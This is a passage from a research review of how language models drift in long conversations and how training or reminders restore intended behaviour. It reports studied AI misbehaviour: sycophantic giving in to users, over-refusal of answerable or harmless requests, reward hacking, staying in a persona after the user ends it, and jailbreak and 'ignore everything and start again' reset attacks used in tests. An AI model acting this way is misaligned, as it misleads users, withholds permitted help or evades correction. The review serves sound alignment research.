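The reminder's effect on tone lasted. Sonnet 4.5 still received full marks on all five questions after 20 further exchanges, and Sonnet 5 stayed near the top of the scale about 100 messages later. Restating the session's original goal, which is closer to what Dongre and colleagues tried, had an effect that faded. The reminder also worked better in the conversation than in the system prompt. Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 3.00 with the reminder in the conversation and 2.57 with it in the system prompt.

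Each half of the reminder corrected a different part of the drift. With only the statement about identity, the models regained their reserve but kept adding explanations to commands. With only the formatting example, they wrote short commands but still expressed preferences.

The identity statement had no particular effect on formatting. The researchers asked Sonnet 5 for four formats that the reminder never mentioned, including a table and a JSON object. It got 82.1% right with no addition, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the placebo about unit conversions. Most of the improvement had disappeared about 100 messages later. Any recent exchange in which the assistant follows a strict format may therefore be enough to improve its next few answers.

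### Recovery or obedience

The reminder tells the model that it has no preferences. The researchers then ask about its preferences, and the judge gives full marks for denying them. A model could score 3 just by following the latest instruction, even if the session still influenced everything else it wrote.

Much of the result seems to come from the models obeying the reminder. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler and 3.00 with the reminder, so it became far more reserved than it had been without the coding session. Opus 4.1 rose from about 0.9 to 2.77, although by this measure it had not drifted at all. Filler isn't quite the same as a clean context, but a reminder that changes an undrifted model this much does more than undo drift. The researchers describe the reminder as a general aid to compliance, not a specific remedy for drift.

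On Sonnet 5, the placebos produced between a quarter and just under half of the reminder's improvement. This is slightly better evidence of recovery because the placebos never mention preferences, so the improvement can't come from obeying an instruction to deny them. However, the placebos' terse examples may have made the answers sound more like a standard assistant.

A fairer test would use an instruction that doesn't mention preferences and asks the model to answer as it would in a new chat. It would then compare those answers with the ones the model gives in an actual new chat. A model that normally says it likes Python should say so in both.

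Steering is another way to avoid the problem, because it changes the model's activations without telling it what to say. The researchers tried this with Qwen 3 32B, using the Assistant Axis published by Lu and colleagues. Stronger steering moved the model's position back towards the ordinary assistant, but its answers didn't become more like the ordinary assistant's. The average score fell by 0.24.

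This is a setback for the idea that returning a model to its usual position also restores its behaviour, though not a decisive one. The researchers tested one model, at one layer, with three strengths of push. They used a constant push rather than activation capping, and they didn't check whether the stronger pushes made the model's writing worse in general. Lu and colleagues had seen a milder version of the same mismatch in the insider-trading conversation, where Qwen's position returned to normal before its behaviour fully did.

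### Why this reminder worked when other requests failed

In Shnaidman's experiment, a request to ignore the earlier conversation restored the baseline in only 2 of 14 cases, while deleting the conversation always restored it. The success of a 78-token reminder in another experiment doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two instructions told the model to do very different things.

The most important difference is how much the added text revealed about the desired answer. Shnaidman's reset was an instruction to rely on factual knowledge, so models still had to work out whether toads are frogs. The reminder in *ContextEcho* stated the position the model was supposed to take, so it resembles Shnaidman's "trusted evidence" condition, in which models read the correct answer and usually gave it.

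The conversations also put different pressure on the models. Shnaidman's simulated user argued three times for a particular wrong answer, and the models usually agreed. In the coding sessions, nobody had to argue that the assistant had a favourite language, so the reminder only had to change how the assistant spoke, without overturning a claim the model had already accepted.

The standards for success also differed. Shnaidman required a close match to the clean context on several measures, and some cases failed narrowly. In the coding experiment, a higher score was always better, so a model could score well above its baseline and still count as restored. Shnaidman's seven models were also small and old, while many in the coding experiment were large commercial models, and larger models may follow such requests better.

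The scripted replies, in which the assistant accepts the new terms, may also have helped, much as the invented exchange did in *Unable to Forget*. A chat user can send the reminder but can't script the assistant's reply.

Researchers could find out which differences matter by testing the same models on both kinds of drift with both kinds of request. For now, the evidence suggests that users should describe the behaviour they want as specifically as possible. A message such as "You are a plain travel assistant with no nautical persona" would probably remove the Captain's voice. But it doesn't address the €260 hotel, so the user should also write, "Keep the hotel under €130 a night."

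## Training models to stop following their own earlier mistakes

A carefully worded reset requires the user to notice the problem and describe what they want instead. Developers can also train a model so that its earlier mistakes affect its next answer less. This research mostly uses the split-instruction test and mainly targets contextual inertia, a model's tendency to keep to its own earlier answers.

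### Where the errors come from

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, researchers sorted conversations by whether the model's final answer was right, then had GPT-4o compare the reasoning in each final answer with the reasoning in the previous reply. The two were usually very similar, and about equally so whether the final answer was right or wrong. The researchers conclude that models reuse their earlier reasoning indiscriminately.

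The ratings support this only in part. The researchers told GPT-4o to rate two answers as strongly similar if the second kept the same steps and changed only the numbers, which is often the right response to a new number. They also judged earlier replies by how the conversation ended, so a wrong reply counted as part of a good history if the model later recovered.

GPT-4o also classified the cause of each wrong final answer. It traced 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies, which either contained a mistake that the tested model repeated or were correct but misleading. The rest were new mistakes in the last turn. The researchers used only problems that the model usually solved when it had all the information at once, so a lack of ability probably wasn't the cause. Earlier replies also caused more than 70% of the failures of two stronger OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5 mini.

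These percentages depend on another language model's judgments. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar ratings when it repeated the comparison of answers, but it wasn't used to repeat the classification of causes.

In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the diagnosis without a judge. They took conversations by Qwen2.5-7B, deleted all the assistant's earlier replies, and had the same model write the final answer again. Its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 78.0% on maths and from 16.8% to 54.5% on software commands. The user's messages were the same both times, so the model's own replies must have caused much of the failure. Accuracy on database queries rose by only 5 points, so other causes probably matter more there.

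An agent can keep repeating a bad pattern after the text that started it has left its context. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed an agent at the same point in a maze with different records of its last four moves. One record led straight towards the current position, and the other went right, left, right, left. The agent read only the latest six rounds, so the four moves soon dropped out of its context. But by then the agent with the right-left record had copied the pattern into its newer moves, and it reached the goal in only 3.1% of attempts. When the software periodically cut the history to a single round, it reached the goal in 32.8%.

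As in Laban and Hayashi's experiment, a model that has gone wrong in this way can often still find the right answer. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, spreading a problem over several messages lowered the success rate of a single attempt by more than 20% on average, but it lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed by less than 7%. Training may therefore only need to make a good answer more likely, without teaching the model new maths.

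### Rewarding what the model would say in a clean context

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* trains models with RLSTA (Reinforcement Learning with Single-Turn Anchors). One of the paper's examples shows the kind of mistake this method has to correct. A user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy, then explains that he went twice a week for six weeks, that each session lasted two hours, and finally that an hour cost $125. The correct answer is $3,000, but the model answered $600 because in an earlier reply it had invented an insurance policy that paid 80% of the cost.

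The researchers started with 800 school maths problems and had GPT-4o split them into pieces. In some of the resulting conversations, the user supplies the details one at a time. In others, the first message is complete but contains wrong values, and the user corrects them one by one.

They then kept only the conversations in which the model did worse than when it received the full, correct request in a single message. For the Qwen models, this left 400 conversations with added details and 100 with corrections.

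During training, the model writes eight different final replies to each conversation. A program gives a reply 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A second score, the anchor reward, comes from a copy of the original model that doesn't change during training. This copy reads the full request without the conversation, and the software calculates how likely it would have been to write the same reply:

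*R*ₛ = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)¹ᐟⁿ

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the reply, and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the original model gives each token after reading the full request and the preceding tokens of the reply. Taking the *n*th root gives a kind of average, so replies don't score lower just for being longer. The total reward is the correctness score plus one-eighth of *R*ₛ.

Suppose each reply had only four tokens. The original model, which has never seen the invented insurance policy, gives a low probability to the token that introduces it.

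| Reply | Token probabilities | Anchor reward | Correct? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.11 |
| $600 after insurance | 0.9, 0.8, 0.05, 0.8 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.05 |

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes replies that score above the average of their group of eight more likely and the others less likely. If all eight replies are wrong, a reward for correctness alone gives them all zero, and the model learns nothing. The anchor reward still gives them different scores, and would favour a reply that left out the insurance but made an arithmetic mistake.

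The full request on its own is a clean context, so the anchor reward measures how closely a reply matches the model's baseline. RLSTA therefore trains the model for recovery in the sense used so far. After training, the model still reads the whole conversation, and no one has to edit it.

The method also shares the weaknesses of that baseline. If the original model misunderstands the full request, the anchor reward favours the same misunderstanding. The researchers acknowledge that the model's single-message ability limits what RLSTA can achieve.

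The anchor also discourages the model from mentioning its earlier mistakes. For the Lisbon user, a good reply would say that the €260 hotel was over budget. A model given only "two people, four nights, €1,500" would assign that sentence a low probability, because the prompt doesn't mention the hotel. Developers who used this reward for advice would probably need to include such corrections in the full request.

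### What the training changed

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after different kinds of training. Fine-tuning used correct replies as examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) paired a correct reply with one of the model's own wrong ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning used GRPO without the anchor reward.

| Training | Maths, details added | Maths, values corrected | Code, details added |
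|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 66.9% | 31.2% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 74.0% | 69.4% | 31.0% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 63.3% | 52.2% | 31.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 80.3% | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| RLSTA | 85.7% | 82.2% | 35.0% |

RLSTA raised accuracy by about 22 points on maths problems with details added over several messages, and the model then did as well as when it got the whole problem in one message. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of conversation achieved about three-quarters of that gain, so much of the benefit comes from practising on conversations that have gone wrong. The anchor adds a smaller amount.

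The middle column is closest to a reset because the user takes back something they said. In that column, ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly better than RLSTA. Across all four models in the main experiment, the anchor improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 6 points when the user added details, but by less than 1 point when the user corrected details.

The trained models also improved on patterns of correction that weren't in their training. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 56.8% to 79.4% when the user gave a series of wrong details and then corrected them all, but only from 54.2% to 60.0% when each correction came straight after the mistake.

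The researchers trained the models only on maths, so the gains on code are evidence of a more general change. Qwen2.5-7B gained little on code, but the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 37.0% to 55.2%. The researchers also trained a version of Qwen3-4B that can reason before answering. They trained it with reasoning switched off, but its maths accuracy with reasoning switched on still rose from 78.8% to 92.0%.

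Many conversations have no answer key, so the researchers also tried the anchor reward without the points for correctness. This worked about as well as the full method, but they had used an answer checker to choose the training conversations. When they left out that step too, results were lower overall and about equal to those from ordinary reinforcement learning with a checker on the same unselected data. This is still useful for tasks such as writing, where a program can't mark the answer.

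Training a model to rely less on the conversation history could make it miss information it needs. To check for this, the researchers had models summarize very long documents that arrived over several turns. Three of the four models covered more of the important content after RLSTA. The fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, scored about the same as before (44.1%, down from 44.6%).

The summary task doesn't show whether training weakens a model's ability to rely on its own earlier results, because the documents came from the user. An agent diagnosing a phone problem needs that ability to use the results of its earlier checks. GPT-4o's ratings are more encouraging: after RLSTA, final answers still resembled the previous reply in conversations that had gone well, but resembled it less in those that had gone badly.

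### Learning from a copy with a cleaner view

RLSTA gives each reply a single score, whereas *Found in Conversation* uses a clean context to give the model feedback on every token of its final answer. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details. They then ran two copies of this model, one that received all the pieces of the task in a single message and one that received them over a conversation that included its own replies. Training moved the second copy's token probabilities towards those of the first.

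This method, called self-distillation, doesn't need a stronger model to supply the answers. On maths, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7% to 71.7%, which matches the 71.5% that the original model scored when it received all the pieces in one message. The first stage alone, which used examples of patient behaviour, raised the score to only 55.6%, closing less than half the gap. The other four models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores.

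The same study compared training with a system prompt that told the models not to answer until the user had stated every necessary value. With the prompt, accuracy rose for two of the five models and fell for the other three, including a drop from 44.7% to 31.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

In a small additional test, the simulated user gave false values and later corrected them. The trained Llama model got 69.5% of these problems right, compared with 71.0% when the user made no mistakes. The researchers didn't run the untrained model on the same problems, so it isn't clear how much the training helped.

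Zheng and colleagues extend the idea to replies in the middle of a conversation, since a mistake there becomes part of the context for everything that follows. At each of these turns, their method, MAIGO, compares the model's probabilities with those of a copy given the user's messages so far but none of the assistant's replies. MAIGO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks from 52.8% to 66.1%. Without the feedback on middle turns, the average was 4.5 points lower.

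Zheng and colleagues also trained the same model with RLSTA and found smaller gains than the original paper reported. Maths accuracy rose from 70.5% to 77.0%, compared with 82.5% for MAIGO. The training data, simulated user and number of training steps all differed from the original experiment, and they were comparing RLSTA with their own method. Still, their result is a good reason not to expect a 22-point improvement from RLSTA in every setting.

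### Preferring actions that depend on less history

All these methods require a clean version of the task for comparison. Wan and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that an agent repeats itself less when it has read less of its own history.

Context Preference Learning has a model choose two actions at each step, one after reading the whole history and the other after reading only the latest six rounds. DPO then trains the model to prefer the second. The researchers collected 8,000 pairs from eight environments, including a maze, an online shop and the number game 2048. They discarded pairs in which both actions were the same, and nobody had to decide which action was better.

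The table shows average scores over the eight environments before and after training.

| What the agent reads | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| The latest six rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| A history that the software cuts to one round whenever it reaches twelve | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 |

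Training helped Qwen but made almost no difference to Llama. Shortening the history helped both models far more than training did. Even after training, Qwen did worse with its whole history than the untrained version did with only the latest six rounds. Qwen did best with both training and a shortened history.

The method can't distinguish an old mistake from an old fact. If a user gives a €1,500 limit in the first message and asks for a hotel twenty messages later, the action that ignores the limit comes from the shorter context, so training would favour it. The method also can't correct a mistake within the latest six rounds, because both contexts include that mistake.

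### Rewarding a model for waiting

Another approach is to prevent the first mistake. A model that waits until it knows enough has no wrong answer to repeat later.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLAAR, a method that rewards models for recognising that they can't answer yet. It uses 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 programming problems, again split into pieces. In nine out of ten training conversations, the user eventually reveals every piece, and the model earns a point for a correct final answer. In the rest, the user holds back some of the pieces, and the model earns a point for declining to answer.

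The researchers train the model with GRPO on whole conversations in which it writes every reply, so it can learn how an early guess affects a later answer. Training starts with complete problems in a single message. The researchers then split the problems into pieces, up to a maximum of five. They add another piece only once the model's average reward reaches 80% of its level on complete problems. Without these gradual steps, models rarely answered correctly in long conversations at first, so they had little to learn from.

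When instructions were split across messages, Qwen3-8B's scores averaged 62.6% of its single-message scores over four tasks before training and 75.1% after. When information was missing, the trained model declined to answer 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%.

Too much of this training makes a model useless. The researchers varied the share of conversations with missing information while training the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

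| Share with missing information | Split score as a share of single-message score | Declined when information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

At 50%, the model had learned to decline almost everything, including questions it could have answered. Declining is easier to learn than solving a problem, so a high score in the last column means little by itself.

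*ICPO* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a wider range of responses to an ambiguous request. The name stands for Illocution-Calibrated Policy Optimization, and "illocution" means what a speaker is trying to do by saying something. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to remove one or two necessary facts from some of the problems in a large maths collection. The model earns a point for answering a complete problem correctly, or for responding to an incomplete one by asking a question, discussing the problem, hedging or refusing. DeepSeek-V3 classifies the responses to incomplete problems. The training algorithm is again GRPO.

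On split maths problems, ICPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 35.4% to 55.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same collection reached 47.2%, but it also made models more likely to answer ambiguous requests directly. Wang and colleagues' figures show that ICPO's average gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was about 22% for the two models they trained. They describe this gain as 75%, but their figures give 75% only in comparison with the untrained models.

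ICPO rewards a useful question and a vague refusal equally, so it doesn't train a model to choose which question to ask. It also uses only single-message problems, so the model gets no training in recovering from a bad reply.

Neither RLAAR nor ICPO directly addresses a request that looks complete but turns out to be wrong. If the Lisbon user says €1,500 and later corrects it to €1,200, the assistant has no reason to hold back its first budget, but it has to replace that budget after the correction. RLSTA's corrected problems represent this situation. Waiting also wouldn't have stopped the Captain from recommending the €260 hotel, because the assistant already knew the user's limit.

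The two approaches may work well together. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* compared RLSTA with the published results for RLAAR on Qwen2.5-7B. RLAAR averaged 76.4% of single-message performance across four tasks, compared with 74.4% for RLSTA. RLSTA's average rose to 77.3% when a system prompt also told the model to hold back if information was missing.

### Beyond maths and honest corrections

The largest model trained with any of these methods had 14 billion parameters, and most of the models were old by the time the papers appeared. The failures of o3 and GPT-5 mini suggest that stronger models have the same problem, but they don't suggest that the same training would fix it. The tasks are mostly ones a program can mark, such as maths, code and database queries, and they don't involve tone or flattery.

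The simulated users may be a more serious limitation, because they are nearly always cooperative and their corrections are always true. A model could do very well on RLSTA's corrected problems by believing whatever the user said last. That habit would be harmful when a user insists on something false, such as that London isn't the capital of the UK.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) treats giving in to unsupported pressure and failing to accept good evidence as opposite errors. Its test presents each question under six conditions, including correct and incorrect pressure from the user and information that supports or contradicts the model's usual answer. The paper's remedy adjusts the model's attention without training, but the test could also show whether models trained with RLSTA have learned to evaluate corrections or simply accept them.

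RLSTA might increase or reduce sycophancy. It could make a model quicker to accept a user's false claim, but it could also help the model abandon its earlier agreement if the user later withdrew the claim.

Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, train models directly against sycophancy, using GRPO with a five-part reward for resisting pressure, using the information provided, keeping a consistent position, avoiding mere agreement, and being factually correct. This reduced the influence of an answer suggested by the user by up to 17 points on a standard test, even though training hadn't included that form of pressure. The result shows more resistance to pressure, but not whether a model that had already given in would return to its original answer. The consistency reward could make that harder if a model learned to be consistent with its mistakes.

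The experiments on contextual inertia also provide little evidence about persona drift, because they mostly use maths and code, and Lu and colleagues found only slight persona drift in coding conversations. A model could therefore get much better at maths problems split across several turns and still stay in a persona it had drifted into, such as the Captain.

Nobody seems to have published a training experiment on explicit requests to change the subject. *Beyond Continuity* tested models on abrupt changes of topic but didn't train them. Its method of joining two unrelated conversations could produce training data for RLSTA, with the first request of the second conversation used as the full request. The data would also have to include conversations in which the user changes the subject but still needs an earlier fact. Otherwise the model might learn to ignore the €1,500 whenever the user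 mentioned something new.

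## Training models to return to their intended conduct

Developers can use a program to check whether a physical therapy bill comes to $3,000, but not whether an assistant has stopped flattering somebody. To train judgement, honesty or character, they need another source of feedback. This can be a second model that grades replies against a written standard, or the assistant's own behaviour when nobody is pressuring it.

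### Practising on pushback

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training of the first kind. The company sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that subject had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. In a typical failure, Claude heard one side of a quarrel and agreed that the other person was in the wrong.

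People also pushed back most often when discussing relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with 15% on average elsewhere. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Pushback may not explain the whole difference, since people probably argue more when they care more about the answer, and those conversations may be harder in other ways.

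Anthropic then used the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, to write synthetic conversations about relationships. Claude produced two responses to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the responses followed the company's constitution.

Anthropic tested the new models with the prefilled method described above, having them continue real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved on other subjects. This is a better test of recovery than the one in which Opus 4.5 scored 10%, because every conversation already contained sycophancy to correct.

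In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 resisted the pressure by making better use of the history. It replied that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A model in a clean context couldn't have given that answer.

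The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Opus 4.7 differs from Opus 4.6 in many other ways, and Anthropic says it can't make causal claims unless it compares Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the data. The improvement on other subjects could have come from the relationship training carrying over, or from an unrelated change that made Opus 4.7 less sycophantic overall.

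The test may favour the newer model. Claude models graded both the training responses and the test, so training may partly have taught Opus 4.7 to write responses that Claude graders score highly. If Opus 4.6 wrote some of the failed conversations, choosing them for the test would also have put it at a disadvantage. The result is still good evidence that this kind of recovery can improve a lot between one model and the next.

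### Starting from bad reasoning

Another approach is to begin training from a mistake and reward the model for recovering from it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, did this with models that reason before they answer. They first had a 32-billion-parameter model continue from 200 words of reasoning by a much smaller, less safe model, and its share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 72% to 35%.

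The RECAP method includes flawed beginnings of reasoning in training. It inserts reasoning that leads towards helping if a request is harmful, and towards refusing if a request is harmless but sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The model continues from there, and its reward depends only on the final answer. The model is trained only on the words it wrote itself, so it doesn't learn to produce the flawed beginning.

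The researchers trained models on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 maths problems, which had no inserted reasoning. For comparison, they also trained the same models on the same prompts with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play.

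| Training | Safe answers, normal start | Safe answers, bad start | Safe answers to jailbreaks | Helpfulness on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 90.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 91.9% |

Ordinary training made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. RECAP avoided the extra refusals, probably because it also trained the model to abandon unnecessary ones. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, both methods scored 96.8% in the last column.

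What the model learns depends on the mix of openings used in training. When every safety prompt came with bad reasoning already inserted, the model didn't learn to start well on its own. Inserting good reasoning worked worse than inserting nothing, because the model could earn its reward by continuing that reasoning.

Peng and colleagues also used a verbal reset as an attack. After the model had recovered from bad reasoning, they told it to ignore everything so far and start again, then inserted the same bad reasoning. By the third round, safe answers had fallen from 79% to 70% with ordinary training, but only from 99% to 97% with RECAP.

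These models had to recover from a few hundred words of their own apparent reasoning about one request, not from ten messages of agreeing with a user who was enjoying it. The design could extend to that case. For example, training could start from the Captain's speeches and reward the model for writing a plain budget that includes a sensible hotel. RLSTA already does something similar for maths. For flattery, the reward would have to come from a grader like Anthropic's.

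### Answering as though the pressure were absent

Consistency training needs no grader because it uses the model's own answers as targets. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first record the model's answer to a plain question. They then add pressure to the question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong, and fine-tune the model to give its original answer to the new version. The anchor reward in RLSTA also uses the model's own baseline as its target.

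A variant called activation consistency training works on the numbers inside the network instead of the words. It reduces this quantity:

loss = average of ‖*h*(pressured) − *h*₀(clean)‖²

*h* stands for the activations of the model in training and *h*₀ for those of the original model. The average covers every layer and the text that both prompts share at the end. Unlike activation capping, this method changes the weights, so it requires no intervention while the model runs.

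Google's Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training. Training on words raised this to 79.5%, and training on activations raised it to 80.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86.0% to 89.2% with training on words and to 86.7% with training on activations, though the second gain is within the margin of error. It was important to train on the model's own answers. When the researchers instead trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 90% to 66%.

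All these sycophancy tests put the question and the pressure in a single message, so they measure resistance to pressure rather than recovery from drift. Two later studies used longer conversation histories.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems given in pieces, guided by a frozen copy of the model that saw the whole problem. They then placed a wrong solution in the conversation as if the assistant had written it. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model still got 89.3% right. When the same wrong number came from the user as a hint, the untrained model got 63.1% right and the trained model 88.3%.

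The researchers also tested a prompt that told the untrained model to reset before answering against training. On maths problems given in pieces, the prompt raised accuracy from 65.9% to 72.8%, and training raised it to 82.5%. Training was clearly better in this rare direct comparison of the two methods, though the task had an answer key.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests training on tone, which has no single correct answer, in 20-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B. This model tends to write increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its work. The simulated user wrote only rejections such as "I don't think that's right, try again". The researchers trained the model toward its own calm answer to the original request, sometimes with the tone edited to fit the conversation. The table shows how often another model judged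 the reply at turn 20 to be highly distressed.

| Training | Everyday requests | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary instruction examples | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| Consistency of words | 0% | 0% |
| Consistency of activations | 89.6% | 86.7% |

Training on words eliminated the problem, while training on activations mostly made it worse. The researchers say this is because the clean prompt contains only the question, so the rejections and the model's replies to them have nothing in it to match. This leaves the target for training on activations poorly defined. Training on words avoids this because it needs only a good final reply.

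This is the clearest evidence that training can restore a model's manner late in a conversation. But the user rejected every answer regardless of its quality, and the judge scored only distress. A model could get a perfect score by calmly repeating itself, which would not help a user who had found a real mistake.

### Whether the lesson carries over

Developers can't train a model on every way a conversation might go wrong, so it matters whether training on one kind of drift helps with another. Gautam and colleagues found that it sometimes does. Word-level training on jailbreaks alone cut a model's average distress on puzzles from 4.50 to 0.81 on a ten-point scale and a measure of its sycophancy by 58%. Surprisingly, it didn't make the model any harder to jailbreak.

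Training against distress carried over less well. The model became more likely to accept a misleading argument, perhaps because it had learned to engage politely with whatever the user said. Training on activations to reduce sycophancy also raised the distress score, from 4.50 to 5.91.

The reward training by Mohsin and Fox had similarly uneven effects. It reduced giving in to a follow-up challenge by only 0 to 4 points, far less than it reduced the influence of a suggested answer. A follow-up challenge is closer to what happens in a long conversation.

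Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well when nobody is pressuring it. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani tested what happens when it doesn't. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in particular ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some of the models confirmed users' wrong answers to simple arithmetic problems. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced this sycophancy, and the others tended to increase it. Results were much better for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

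Africa and Mani propose that making a model more consistent removes faults that appear erratically but strengthens those that appear reliably. They built the faults in deliberately, so their figures don't predict what would happen to an ordinary assistant. But the concern applies to Claude's relationship advice, because Claude was sometimes sycophantic even when nobody pushed back. If its first answer was flattering, a model trained to repeat that answer would repeat the flattery. For the Lisbon user, the first answer is probably a sensible budget, so consistency is a safer goal.

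### Rewarding a stable character

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models in character as patients, students and chat partners, so that other systems could practise on them. A model playing a depressed patient often becomes cheerful after a few kind words, which makes it useless for training a counsellor.

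Their remedy is a reward from another model, which compares each line with the description of the persona:

consistency = lines that fit the persona ÷ all lines

Reinforcement learning with this reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. The score stayed high in longer conversations.

Developers could use a similar reward to keep an assistant in its normal character, but the reward could also make a role harder to leave. Suppose the description says "a sea captain", and the user ends the game after six of ten replies. An assistant that then answers plainly scores 0.6, because its last four replies don't fit the description. One that ignores the user and carries on as the captain scores 1, so training would favour carrying on. With a description such as "a travel assistant who plays characters when asked and stops when asked",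 the plain replies would score well.

Another of the paper's measures checks each line against everything the speaker said earlier. It would count withdrawing the €260 hotel as a fault. Abdulhai and colleagues used this measure for evaluation, not in their main training, and they acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of tone or perspective. They didn't test whether a trained model could leave its role, so the danger is a prediction based on how the reward works. One hint of it in practice is Anthropic's statement that Claude's effort to stay consistent within a conversation makes it harder for Claude to change direction after sycophantic replies.

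### Dropping too much

A model can also learn to abandon context that the user wanted. In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues gave a Gemma model up to 32 innocuous facts about a famous person, then asked for its name and what it was known for. Given all 32, the model took on the identity of harmful figures 93% of the time and of harmless ones, such as Ada Lovelace, 97% of the time. After the researchers trained it to ignore facts about Hitler, it never took on any of the 44 identities they tested. Training it to ignore facts about Gandhi instead had the same effect.

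The model generalised impressively from a single example, but it had learned to reject every identity, harmful or not. Nobody in the test had asked for a character, so rejecting one wasn't necessarily wrong. The researchers didn't test whether the model would still play a captain for a user who wanted one.

In jailbreak experiments by Irpan and colleagues, training Gemini 2.5 Flash on response text cut the success rate of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. It also cut the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers had left out the examples that developers normally add to prevent this, so the drop might be smaller in a commercial model.

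One prompt asked Gemini to play a cocky know-it-all and explain how to extract an ingredient for an illegal drug. After training on words, Gemini dropped the character and gave a stock refusal, while after training on activations, it stayed in character but withheld the instructions. The second reply is closer to the good actor in Anthropic's constitution, who changes voice but not values. However, training on activations was less secure overall, since attacks on the same test still succeeded 52.2% of the time.

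The effect of this training on warmth is mostly unknown. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training to be empathetic is part of what makes it give in, but its study reports results only for sycophancy. A model that halved its sycophancy by becoming colder would get the same score as one that did so while staying warm. A fuller test would include users who are right to object and users who want comfort more than a verdict.

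The paired design in RECAP offers a way to limit overcorrection. Developers could match each training conversation in which the user dismisses the Captain with one in which the user changes the subject but wants the Captain to stay. A model that always or never dropped the character would then lose half of its reward.

### Training on explicit resets

A limited search found no study that trains a model on explicit topic resets and then tests it on kinds of drift absent from that training. Such a study could train a model on withdrawn claims and abandoned role-play, then test it on flattery and misread tasks. Researchers could measure recovery using Shnaidman's comparison with a clean context, and isolate the effect of the resets by training a second model on the same conversations without them.

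A small change in the test conversations can reverse the measured effect of training. Gautam and colleagues tested how training Gemma against distress affected the safety of its answers, which they scored from 0 to 100. They gave the model facts about five notorious people, including Hitler and Genghis Khan. Training raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after.
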